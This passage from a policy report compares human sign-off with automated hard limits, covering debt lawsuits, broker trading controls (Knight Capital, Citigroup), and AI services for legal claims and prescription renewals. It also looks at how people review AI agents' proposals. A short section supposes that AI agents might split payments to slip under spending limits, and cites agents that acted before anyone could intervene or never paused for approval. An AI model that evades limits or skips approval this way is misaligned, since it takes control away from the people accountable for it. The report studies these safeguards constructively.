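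A low rate proves even less, since Equity for Growth approved fewer than two promotions a month and still passed misleading ones. Experiments on automation bias also suggest that people who look at a machine's output often accept its mistakes. A firm can lower each person's rate by spreading signatures over more people, or by leaving files open on a screen while the signer does something else. So the rate is useful mainly for catching the worst cases, which takes very little effort.

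The employer also often sets the pace of review. Cigna tracked its doctors' speed, and the Hanna firm expected a review to take under a minute. A regulator that punished only the person who signed would leave the employer's pressure to work fast in place.

### Remedies compared

The Hanna settlement of January 2016 contains the most detailed remedy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016) bars the firm from suing until it has documents from the original lender that show the debtor's name and the amount claimed. The firm also needs either a signed document that opened the account or evidence that the debtor used it. If a debt buyer is suing, the firm must have the paperwork for each sale of the debt.

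The lawyer responsible for the suit must log in to the debtor's file, which leaves an electronic record, review the lender's documents, and then certify in writing that the suit complies with the order. For facts such as the debtor's address or a past bankruptcy, the lawyer can rely on methods "proven to be historically reliable and accurate", which would presumably include software with a good track record. This leaves the lawyer more time for the documents that show whether the debt exists.

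| | California's SB 1120 | Hanna order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A clinician competent in the medical issue | The lawyer responsible for the suit |
| Evidence to review | Treating doctor's recommendation, clinical history where applicable, individual circumstances | Original account documents |
| Named reviewer | Yes, with a direct telephone number for the treating doctor | Yes, as the lawyer on the court record |
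| Record of each review | No specific log of the file being opened | Electronic log-in and written certification |
| Minimum time | None | None |
| Cap on approvals | None | None |

The evidence requirement is probably the most valuable of these, because it applies before anyone signs and an inspector can test it later by sampling files. The log-in record helps to show that a lawyer opened the file, but not that they read it, and the order doesn't require the firm to record how long the file stayed open. Naming the reviewer takes almost no effort but works only if someone uses the name, and a debtor who ignores a lawsuit is unlikely to call the lawyer who filed it.

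The settlement also included a $3.1 million penalty, or about $9 for each of the 350,000 suits. The firm and its three partners were jointly liable for the penalty and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The new paperwork may well have been the greater deterrent for a business that collected millions of dollars a year this way, because the paperwork raised the cost of every later suit.

Neither California nor the CFPB chose a cap, and a cap could cause delays. Some files take two minutes and others an hour, so a cap low enough for the hard files would hold up the easy ones. In medicine, it could add to delays like those in Washington State. But a cap could be set high enough to catch only volumes that one person couldn't possibly review. At five minutes a suit, one lawyer can review 24,000 suits in a 2,000-hour year. The Hanna lawyer signed almost three times as many, and a cap of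 24,000 a year would have stopped the practice in the spring of the first year.

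## Brokers' hard limits on automated share trading

A share-trading program can send 1,000 orders a second, too many for anyone to approve individually. US law instead requires a licensed broker to set limits in advance and automatically check every order against them. The broker in effect signs off on any order within the limits, and is accountable for every order that passes. The rule dates from 2010, so there has been time to see how it fails.

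### Trading under a broker's name

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange. A hedge fund has to trade through a member, and its orders carry the member's identification code. The member is legally responsible for all trading under that code. By 2010 some brokers were letting clients with fast trading programs send orders to the exchange without going through the broker's own systems. Some of these brokers checked nothing before the orders arrived, a practice known as "naked" access. Others relied on the client's assurance that it had suitable controls.

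The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 to stop this. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share. If the broker took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The broker might then be unable to pay for the trades, and its failure could hurt firms that had never dealt with the client.

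### What the broker's computer checks

Under the rule, a broker must have automatic controls that reject a bad order before it reaches the exchange. These controls must enforce a credit limit for each client and a capital limit for the broker itself, and catch probable mistakes, such as orders that are absurdly priced, far too large or sent repeatedly. Other checks block orders that would break trading rules, such as an order for a share the client isn't allowed to trade.

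Each broker sets its own limits after looking at the client's finances and trading patterns, and must record its reasons. The SEC doesn't set these limits, just as the FCA sets no cap on approvals of UK promotions. By law, the controls must be "reasonably designed" for that broker's business.

Suppose a fund has a credit limit of $10 million and has already sent orders worth $7.2 million today. Its program now sends an order to buy 20,000 shares at up to $50.10 each, when the market price is $50.00. The order is worth $1,002,000, and the broker's computer might check it as follows:

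| Check | Broker's setting | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Approved account, share not restricted | Both true | Pass |
| Trading halt | No orders during a halt | No halt | Pass |
| Price | Within 3% of the market price | 0.2% above | Pass |
| Size | No more than $2 million | $1.002 million | Pass |
| Repetition | No more than three identical orders in a second | First | Pass |
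| Credit | No more than $10 million in total | $8.202 million | Pass |

The order goes to the exchange. Suppose a bug then makes the program send the same order every thousandth of a second. The second order takes the total to $9.204 million and passes. The third would take it to $10.206 million, so the computer rejects it, and the fund ends up with one unwanted order. With no limits, two minutes of this would have produced orders worth about $120 billion.

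The credit check worked because it counted orders as the fund sent them. If it had counted only completed purchases, the fund could have sent thousands more orders before the first purchase registered. Some traders had asked the SEC to have brokers count only completed trades, since many strategies cancel most of their orders. The SEC refused, but it lets a broker count unfilled orders at less than full value if a tested model supports the discount.

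The same checks would miss a simpler mistake. If somebody at the fund had meant to buy 2,000 shares but typed 20,000, the order would have passed every check in the table. The limits can stop an order that is too big for this client, but they contain no information about what the client meant to buy.

### Who controls the limits

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It can buy the software, but only from a company independent of the client, and only the broker may decide to change a setting. A client can add stricter limits of its own, but it can't supply the broker's software, even if its technology is better, because the SEC thought such a client would in effect be "policing itself".

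Some firms objected that an independent check would slow their orders, and one warned that the delay could destroy the business model for certain kinds of trading. The SEC made no exception for the financial limits, but it lets a broker assign some of the regulatory checks, by written contract, to a client that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The first broker remains responsible and must keep reviewing how well the client performs those checks.

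Every year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Several firms wanted a compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. The SEC insisted on the chief executive so that the most senior manager would have a reason to make sure the controls worked.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a year after the rule began to apply, a faulty software update cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

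Knight's SMARS program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

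In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing it in stages on the eight SMARS servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one server. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

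The first warnings were automatic emails that Knight's systems started sending staff at about 8:01 on the morning the exchange programme began. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", and 97 were sent before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's order. While trying to fix the problem with SMARS still connected to the market, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

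In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

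### The missing limit

Knight had checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but very few between SMARS and the market. Nothing compared the number of shares leaving SMARS with the number that customers had ordered. SMARS had a price limit, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

Knight also lacked the automatic firm-wide capital limit that the rule required. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was busy.

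Knight built up its $6.65 billion of positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working $100 million limit would have stopped SMARS in about 40 seconds. If the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $7 million by then. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that even a badly chosen limit would have prevented nearly all the damage, provided it could block orders.

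### Why the certificate didn't reveal it

Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate that March. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake.

Better wording in the certificate wouldn't have helped Knight, because the chief executive and all eight employees believed that the firm complied. The problem was the reviews behind the certificate. Staff listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but they didn't ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so they didn't notice that a control was missing. Their written description of the controls was still incomplete when the chief executive signed, and they disagreed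 about whether some of the reviews required them to judge the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its others could also send bad orders, even though the accident had given it good reason to.

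Knight settled for $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Unlike the approvers of UK minibonds, Knight had a lot of its own money at stake, but this didn't make it guard against a danger that nobody there had thought of.

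### The European rules

EU law puts more weight on testing. A firm must test a trading algorithm before using it and again after any material change. Systems must also be able to handle twice the busiest trading of the past six months. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives supervisors non-binding guidance on applying the law. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) suggests retesting after a firm retrains a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change.

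The EU's limits resemble the American ones. Firms must use hard blocks, which a trader can't override. ESMA distinguishes these from soft blocks, which warn the trader and can be dismissed. When an algorithm splits an order, ESMA expects the firm to check the running total of the pieces as well as each piece. Knight needed this check, which is meant to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

Firms must have someone on the trading desk and someone independent of it monitor their algorithms in real time. They also need a kill function, which can cancel all of an algorithm's outstanding orders at once. If an outside supplier provides the algorithm, the firm should be able to stop it without the supplier's consent. At Knight, staff had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they went on looking for the bug while the system kept trading.

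A firm that gives clients direct access to the market is responsible for their compliance. It must run its own checks, separate from the client's, and only it may change them. According to ESMA, the rules on algorithms apply when a computer has chosen the price, timing or size of an order, even if a trader authorises each order before it goes out. The trader's approval therefore does not replace the automatic limits.

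### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business tried to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong box, creating an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The business had both a human check and hard blocks in place. An FCA notice published in May 2024 describes what each safeguard did.

A pop-up box listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed every warning that could be dismissed. Two hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second box then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Further automatic controls blocked or suspended most of the rest while an algorithm began to sell in small pieces. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it.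 One index of European shares fell by about 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

One team monitoring the trades saw alerts but didn't escalate them, and another sent its first email about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket of shares. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. The London desk had a limit of $2 billion on each company's shares, but this order averaged about $1.3 billion per company, so much of it could pass. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, added £33.88 million in its first case under its algorithmic trading rules, as the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) reported.

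### What regulators have found since

ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade limits in 2024 because Nordic share prices had fallen suddenly in 2022. Most firms had built such limits into their trading, but their methods differed and were "not always robust".

In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade limits at all of them, but weaknesses in how the limits were supervised. Some firms hadn't recorded who was responsible for the limits, and some compliance staff understood them too poorly to challenge the traders. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) says that it required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten firms.

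These findings are encouraging evidence that firms have limits, but neither regulator published how often bad orders still reach the market. A firm's own view of its controls is also limited evidence, since Knight's staff would have described theirs as adequate in July 2012, the month before those controls failed.

American cases continue, though some concern fairly small faults. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a 2026 settlement with a broker that allowed prices to differ from the market price by 5% on shares above $50, when the exchange's guideline for an obvious error was 3%. The broker also had no system for reviewing traders' decisions to override soft blocks. Rule 15c3-5 seems secure for now. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal several major trading rules, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback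 of Core Regulation* (2026) lists only conforming amendments to Rule 15c3-5.

Regulators have so far applied existing rules to AI. ESMA notes that some firms use neural networks and generative AI to decide what to trade, often with no human involved before the order goes out, and asks them to allow for this when setting their limits. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of the algorithms, and the firm must be able to explain how AI affects trading decisions. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class trading as a high-risk use. In the US, Dewan reports in *FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report Highlights GenAI and Cyber Threats* that FINRA, which oversees brokers, has warned that AI agents can perform tasks on their own but may also hallucinate.

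### What carries over to AI agents

A hard limit works the same way however the machine reached its decision. A broker can reject an order at an absurd price without knowing whether a simple formula or a neural network chose it. This makes limits especially useful for controlling AI agents that pay bills, issue refunds or buy goods, since their reasoning is often difficult to explain.

The details of the trading rules are also useful for setting limits on an agent's spending. A limit should count payments when the agent requests them, not when the bank completes them, and should cover every copy of the agent. The SEC lets a broker divide a client's $1 million credit limit among five exchanges at $200,000 each, but the broker can't raise one exchange's limit on the grounds that the client hasn't used another's. A firm that runs 50 copies of an agent and allows each to spend £5,000 a day has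 approved total spending of £250,000 a day.

Agents may also split their actions to stay within a limit. ESMA tells firms to stop traders from splitting a blocked order to get it through, and an agent blocked from paying a £900 bill might try two payments of £450. A daily spending limit would cap the damage, but only checking payments against the bill would detect the split. The person or firm accountable for the agent should control these checks, and neither the agent nor the customer should be able to loosen them.

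Limits on money also cap losses. A client that buys shares within a $10 million limit can't lose more than $10 million on them. The law could therefore require an approver to hold capital or insurance in proportion to the limits it grants, which would give the approver a reason to keep those limits low.

Limits are much less effective when the harm depends on what an action means or whom it affects, as it already can in share trading. The SEC lets brokers look for market manipulation after the trades because a manipulative order can be normal in price and size. Whether an investment suits a customer depends on the customer's finances and aims, so the SEC lets a broker hand that check to another broker who knows them.

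Medicine has far more cases of this kind. A maximum dose would stop an agent from prescribing ten times too much of a drug, much as a price check stops a mistyped order, but it wouldn't stop a normal dose of the wrong drug. A limit of 20 prescriptions a day would reduce the number of patients an agent could harm, but the agent could still harm the first one. The false murder tip in Philadelphia was a single form that was free to send, so any workable limit on money or volume would have let it through.

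## Licensed AI services that start under full human review

Two regulators have let AI services do work that can't be checked against numerical limits, with a plan under which a professional is to review every output at first and fewer later. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) licensed Garfield.Law, a law firm whose software pursues small debts. In Utah, the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Both services are new, so there is more evidence about how review is supposed to be reduced than about what happens afterward.

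### How Garfield pursues a debt

The SRA describes Garfield as the first purely AI-based firm it has authorised to provide regulated legal services. The law firm Dechert dates the announcement to 6 May 2025 and says Garfield uses a large language model. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded the firm with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Law Gazette describes it as a start-up with five employees. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Garfield began by handling debt claims of up to £10,000, and other law firms can offer the service under their own brand.

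The software first drafts a polite reminder to the debtor, which costs the client £2. If the debtor still doesn't pay, the software can prepare and file a court claim for £50, as LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK's First AI-Only Law Firm* reports. It then guides the client through the small claims court as far as trial.

The client has to approve each step before the software takes it. This helps catch factual errors, because the client knows whether the goods arrived and whether the debtor has already paid. But it isn't sign-off, because the client usually has no legal training and wants the money.

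Garfield's software is not allowed to propose case law. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and a ban removes that risk more reliably than asking a solicitor to spot the fakes. The ban probably restricts Garfield little, since most small debt claims depend on an invoice and a contract rather than on precedent.

Named solicitors remain accountable for Garfield's standards (Scottish Legal News, *England*). *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (Law Society of Ireland, 2025) quotes Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, who also stressed solicitors' accountability when he welcomed the licence. Garfield must carry professional indemnity insurance, as other law firms do. A single mistake over a £10,000 debt is unlikely to exhaust a policy, but software can repeat the same mistake in thousands of claims.

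### From every output to a sample

Young planned to check every output at first and later only a sample. The prices help to explain why. If a solicitor takes three minutes to check a £2 letter, an hour of checking brings in £40, which is unlikely to cover the solicitor's pay and overheads. But spending ten minutes on each £50 claim would bring in £300 an hour.

Garfield could therefore check only a sample of the letters and still read every claim. This would also put the closest review where the risk is greater, since a debtor who ignores a claim can lose the case, as happened to many of the people the Hanna firm sued.

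The SRA doesn't appear to have set a number of error-free cases that Garfield must reach before it starts sampling. It licensed Garfield as a law firm and did not separately license the software. An SRA spokesperson said it had authorised LawFairy, another AI firm, "in the same way we authorise any law firm we regulate" (International Bar Association's *Future of law*). So Garfield decides when to relax the checking, subject to the ordinary duty to supervise its work. Its solicitors have a real incentive to be careful because a bad decision could end their careers, but the firm also saves money on every output that nobody reads.

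Garfield's record is hard to judge because neither the firm nor the SRA appears to have published how many claims it has filed, how many failed, or how often a solicitor had to correct the software. Without the correction rate, nobody outside the firm can tell whether checking only a sample of the software's work would be enough.

### Mazur and supervised litigation

Four months after the SRA announced Garfield's licence, a High Court judgment raised doubts about how much litigation work a solicitor can delegate. Conducting litigation is a reserved activity in England and Wales, and doing it without authorisation is a crime. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a dispute over unpaid legal fees, an employee without a practising certificate had handled the claim for the creditor's solicitors. The judge held in September 2025 that such an employee could support a solicitor who was conducting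 litigation but couldn't conduct it, even under a solicitor's supervision. This alarmed firms that bring debt claims in volume, because many of them relied on supervised staff.

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2026. It held that unauthorised staff may do litigation work on behalf of an authorised person, as long as that person remains responsible for the work and supervises it properly.

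Both judgments were about employees, so neither settles what software may do. The High Court's approach would have been a problem for a firm like Garfield once it began sampling, because a solicitor who reads one claim in 20 could hardly argue that they, rather than the software, had conducted the other 19. The appeal ruling makes sampling easier to defend, because it lets a solicitor delegate the work while remaining responsible for it. But it also makes the quality of supervision the central question, and a solicitor who stopped looking at the claims altogether would struggle to show that they were supervising the work.

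### Utah's waiver for Doctronic

Utah instead suspended the rule that would have blocked the service. Since 2024, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to relax a state rule for one company and one product, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025 and published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement lets Doctronic's AI authorise renewals, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice as long as it keeps to the terms.

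A state can't waive federal law. But the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

To renew a prescription, a patient verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks for a more recent prescription on Surescripts, a network that shares prescription records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and lab tests, and applies clinical guidelines to the answers. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. Patients pay $4 per renewal (Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*).

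The system must pass a case to a doctor if it is too complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that the renewal came from an AI. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients can have a free video visit with a doctor if the AI doesn't clear their request.

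Doctronic's list originally covered 191 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injectable drugs. The office has since removed butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It is reassuring that the office was willing to change the list, but both drugs were on it when the service began.

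### Who answers for a wrong renewal

A doctor's name goes on every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this doctor as "an accountable practitioner behind every order", but the October 2025 agreement limits that accountability. Under it, the licensing division won't pursue a Doctronic doctor for unlawful or unprofessional conduct if the doctor was only the named prescriber for the renewal and had no direct contact with the patient.

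This protection probably doesn't cover a doctor who reviews a renewal before it goes out, since that doctor does more than lend a name. The protection matters more once the AI sends renewals by itself. The named doctor could then still face a malpractice claim but, under the agreement's wording, could not lose their licence. For an employed doctor, losing the licence is usually the bigger threat, as the ban was for Huisamen.

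Patients keep their right to sue. The office requires companies to hold malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure by promising to pay claims from their own funds. It doesn't appear to have set a minimum amount for self-insurance, so a company as thinly funded as the UK minibond approvers might qualify.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor and member of Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's liability for patients' injuries (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). Utah has responded at least in part. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, lists changes to Doctronic's terms "to clarify liability". A later agreement with another company, Nolla Health, forbids user terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's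 outputs (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026)).

### The three phases

The October 2025 agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewal itself and a doctor reviews it afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

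The office later changed the first quota so that the AI now advances separately for each group of medicines, once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. This is a big improvement on a single total, because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure pills are little evidence that the AI will renew antidepressants correctly. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes, so if the groups match them, doctors would review at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

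The groups are still broad. The cardiovascular class contains more than 30 drugs, so 250 renewals would average at most about eight per drug, and some rarer drugs might not appear. The new quota also counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Doctronic reports that many people come back for a second or third prescription, so 250 renewals could come from far fewer than 250 people.

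Doctronic says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that it will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a check of every case. The difference could leave 900 of every 1,000 renewals unchecked.

### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The AI's true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero, because an uncommon error may simply not have come up. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 250 cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

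(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

The solution is about 1.2%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, in which they divide 3 by *n* after *n* cases without an error. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Reviewed cases, no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | What the number represents |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% (1 in 83) | One medicine group |
| 1,250 | 0.24% (1 in 417) | Phases one and two as first agreed |
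| 2,250 | 0.13% (1 in 750) | Nine groups of 250, pooled |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | A target for rare, serious harm |

At an error rate of 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious errors. The AI may be far better than this, but 250 cases without a serious error are too few to show it. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, doctors would have to review about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error. If they found one serious error in the 250 cases, the highest plausible rate would rise from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

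The calculation is also accurate only if the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, the true rate could be 2.4%. The calculation also leaves out the mistakes human doctors make with renewals. A rate of 1% might be no worse than ordinary care, so the sensible comparison is with doctors' error rate on the same kinds of renewal.

The quota is much better suited to measuring agreement. If doctors agree with the AI in 91% of 250 cases, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether the AI's routine judgement resembles a doctor's.

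Reviewing 30,000 cases wouldn't be prohibitively expensive. At three minutes each, it would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of one doctor's time. At $150 an hour, this would add $7.50 to the cost of each renewal, nearly twice the $4 that patients pay. Utah could reserve this level of checking for the drugs that do the most harm when wrongly renewed, and accept weaker evidence for vitamins and hay fever tablets.

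Sampling is a slow way to find rare errors. If the AI handles 100,000 renewals a year and makes one serious error in 10,000, it would make about ten serious errors a year, and a 10% sample would contain one of them on average. Complaints and pharmacists' queries might well reveal more of these errors than the sample.

### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published Doctronic's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate.

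The 97% figure is generous, because a renewal counts as appropriate even if one of the doctors objected. Of every 1,000 renewals the AI recommended, the first doctor would have held up about 90, and neither doctor was ready to approve about 30. Some of these would probably have been harmless. Doctronic rated the disagreements it had reported by about the third month as minor to moderate risk at most, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). But outside testers who tried to break the system found potential vulnerabilities.

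The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of these decisions and thought the rest were overcautious, which is better than escalating too little.

These results come from Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor usually wouldn't know about it either, so the two would agree. A better test would have some patients speak to a doctor who hasn't seen the AI's notes. Utah has started an independent evaluation but doesn't appear to have published the results.

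### The medical bodies' objections

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April urging the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to change the dose, and patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment can stay on an outdated treatment for years. They also complained that the state hadn't consulted them before the launch.

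The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that it could cancel the programme at any time. It added that the board's role was advisory. Doctronic also said that doctors were overseeing every prescription in the first phase (Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*).

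These replies were a good reason to let the first phase continue, but they didn't address the objection to the later phases. The American College of Physicians recognised that doctors were reviewing renewals for now, but objected to any plan to let AI approve them without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

The risk of outdated treatment that worries the board comes partly from missing information. Doctronic doesn't tell the doctor who wrote the original prescription about a renewal. It leaves that to the patient, although it does send the data to Surescripts, where a connected records system can find it (Managed Healthcare Executive (2026)). In May the state considered requiring Doctronic to obtain patients' records from their usual doctors (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026)). The state's slides for the board list improved requirements on health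 records and continuity of care. The state and the board have also set up a joint working group.

### Who decides when review may stop

In Utah, a public body must approve the end of full review, which is clearly better than leaving the decision to the firm. The office has also been patient, with Doctronic still in the first phase seven months into the partnership.

But the original agreement gives the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy little to measure Doctronic against. It lists benchmarks, such as how often the AI and doctors agree, but sets no passing rate. The office now describes a numeric agreement rate as the usual condition for lighter review. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office also expects companies to publish the results that led to each change of phase, and to compare how often the AI disagrees with doctors with how often doctors disagree with each other.

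These conditions will soon affect more patients. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Nolla's AI will diagnose mild acne and choose a treatment, which requires more judgement than renewing a doctor's existing prescription.

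The AI may also change after doctors have checked it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its escalations overcautious. This would spare some patients a delay, but the 250 reviewed cases would then come from an older, more cautious version. The agreement doesn't require the count to restart after such a change, and it sets no error rate at which doctors would have to go back to reviewing everything.

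## How well people check what AI systems propose

Utah's case for reducing review at Doctronic depends on doctors noticing the AI's mistakes in the first 250 renewals of each group. Recent experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers notice most mistakes. In five studies from 2026, people checking the work of AI systems or colleagues missed between 35% and 86% of the errors. The reviewers included programmers, dermatologists and radiologists, so lack of training doesn't explain all the missed errors.

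### What users do with approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file under its original settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. A later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. The two figures may cover different users or kinds of request, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful.

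Many users avoid the requests altogether. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. According to Blockchain News, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the agent 750 times did so in more than 40%. Some of this difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach their 750th session.

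The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks unusual. This is a sensible way to supervise programming, where the user can usually undo a bad change, but it is much less suitable for consequential actions, because the user has to notice the problem before the agent finishes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 incidents and found 60 in which nobody had a chance to intervene in time. In some, the agent acted faster than anyone could react, and in others it never paused for approval.

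### Why a high approval rate proves little

A reviewer who approves 97% of requests could be excellent or useless. If three in every 100 commands are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, but so does someone who rejects three in 100 at random and lets through nearly all the bad ones. Most commands in a programming session are probably safe and routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

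According to the same article, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a particular action. So they are willing to push back when they have an opinion about what they are reading. The gap doesn't prove that they neglect to check individual actions, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design.

Some requests are also impossible to judge from what the user sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script would do.

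To measure how well somebody reviews, a researcher needs to know which proposals are wrong and count how many of them the reviewer catches.

### Experiments with known errors

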